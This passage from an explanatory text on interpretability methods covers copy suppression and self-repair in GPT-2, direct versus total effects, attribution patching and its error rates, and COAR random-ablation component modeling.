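*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found both kinds in GPT-2 Small. It studied head 10.7, one of the heads that lowered the correct name's logit in sentences about Mary and John. In "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict that "love" will come again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. It also does this on ordinary text, whenever earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. When McDougall and colleagues restricted the head to this mechanism, it kept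 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions, averaged over web text.

Copy suppression explains part of the self-repair in the name task. When researchers ablate the name mover heads, heads 10.7 and 11.10 have a weaker prediction of "Mary" to suppress, so they lower its logit less. These two heads account for 39% of the compensation by later components. Much of the rest comes from heads that contributed little before the ablation but copy the name after it.

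It is still unclear why a model would have such backup heads. *Explorations of Self-Repair* speculates that an earlier component signals that a name needs copying, and that the first head able to copy it does so and removes the signal. If we ablated that head, the signal would remain and a later head would respond to it. One piece of evidence for this is that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. But heads that attend to the previous token don't seem to have backups, so the idea can't apply to every function.

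### Which effect should count?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether responsibility for a prediction belongs to the component that produced it in the intact model or to the components that compensate after ablation. When a component has a backup, the direct effect can correctly show that it supplied the answer on this occasion, while the total effect correctly shows that the prediction doesn't depend on it. The total effect is therefore the one to use for deciding which components to delete, and the direct effect is the one that helps explain how the model arrived at a particular answer.

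If later components erase most of what a component wrote, its direct contribution exaggerates its role even in the normal run, and the low total effect is not an underestimate. We therefore need to know why the two measures differ before we can say which one is misleading.

*Explorations of Self-Repair* argues that self-repair usually does limited damage to the search for components involved in a task, because a few components have far larger effects than the rest and still stand out after partial compensation. Components near the cutoff are more likely to be misclassified, and a component with a perfect backup can be missed entirely.

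The two measures should agree under fairly specific conditions:

- later components don't respond to the output, or their responses cancel for the logits being measured;
- the final divisor stays fixed, or its change has little effect on the chosen score;
- the replacement output contributes nothing to that score.

The last feed-forward block always meets the first condition, because only the final normalization and the unembedding use its output. Other late components often come close. For example, McDougall and colleagues measured head 10.7's effect along separate paths and found that most of its effect on the loss is direct.

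### Attribution patching

Measuring total effects is expensive because every component needs its own forward pass. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n

Here n is the component's output on the original prompt, n′ is its output on the comparison prompt, and ∂L/∂n is the gradient of the measured output L. Computing this for each pair of prompts takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

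The gradient includes routes through later blocks. In the extended toy model, the direct route from m^2 to A's lead has gradient (1, −0.5), and the route through the third attention block adds (0, −0.5), for a total of (1, −1). Removing m^2 is a change of (−2, −2), so the estimate is (−2, −2) · (1, −1) = 0, which is the correct total effect. If we kept only the direct route and froze the divisor, the same formula would give the direct effect.

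The estimate is exact here because the third attention block is linear. In the original toy model, the gradient of A's logit at the first attention block's output is (4, 2), so replacing that output, (0, 1), with (0, −1) gives an estimated change of −4. The actual change is only −1.5. Both neurons reach zero partway through this change and stay there, so the feed-forward blocks write nothing. The second attention block now reads (1, −1) and writes (0.5, 0), so the final vector is (1.5, −1) and A's logit is 1.5 instead of 3.

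Kramár and colleagues identify two ways in which the gradient-based method can miss important components. If an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, small changes in its queries or keys have almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even when a large change would have an effect. The method can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but a 10% error that makes the indirect effect −0.99 shrinks the estimated total to 0.01.

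They address the first problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only after that step. For the second, they block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates, so that opposing routes can't cancel in every estimate. In Pythia-12B, this greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

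Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared the estimates with activation patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. They took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. They also tested a correction based on second derivatives. With δ for the change in the component's output and H for the matrix of second derivatives of L, it adds

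½ δᵀHδ

to the estimate. The multi-step version divides δ into smaller steps and applies the correction at each one. Some of the results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
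| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

Zhang and Wang emphasize the 82% reduction in error for Llama on the name task. On the factual tasks, the correction barely helps and leaves an error of about half the range. Those tests replaced a token with a random one, which may change the model's computation too much for a local approximation. On the Pythia name task, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

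Most of the error in attribution patching appears to come from the later network's response, not from the nonlinearity of the patched component. This agrees with Baroni and colleagues' finding that removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The error can greatly change the ranking of individual components. Head 4.11 in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. These error rates are for gradient estimates of the total effect and don't apply to direct logit attribution.

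### Component modeling

Shah and colleagues estimate effects from many random ablations instead of gradients. Their method, COAR, removes a random 5% or 10% of a model's components, records the output for a given input, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then fits a linear model:

predicted output = b + the sum of w_i over the components i that remain

The weight w_i estimates how much component i adds to the output, averaged over runs in which various other components are removed. It therefore includes indirect effects. The fitted model can also predict the result of removing several components together.

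The main tests used image classifiers, and the output was the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. Shah and colleagues trained COAR on 100,000 random ablations of a ResNet-50 with 22,720 components, then tested it by removing new random sets of 5% of the components. COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual outputs, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing each component alone. This test somewhat favors COAR, which was trained on the same kind of ablation, but COAR also did better when the number of removed components differed from training. Shah and colleagues report that COAR also makes useful predictions for two language models, GPT-2 and Phi-2.

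The weights were accurate enough to guide changes to a model. Removing eight components chosen by their weights lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while overall accuracy stayed about the same.

Random ablation only partly solves the problem of backups. Suppose either of two components is enough to raise the output by 1. Removing one alone has no effect, so single ablations give both a score of 0. If each is missing in 5% of runs, COAR gives each a weight of only about 0.05, because removing one matters only when the other is also gone. Removing more components at once would reveal more of the redundancy but take the model further from its normal operation.
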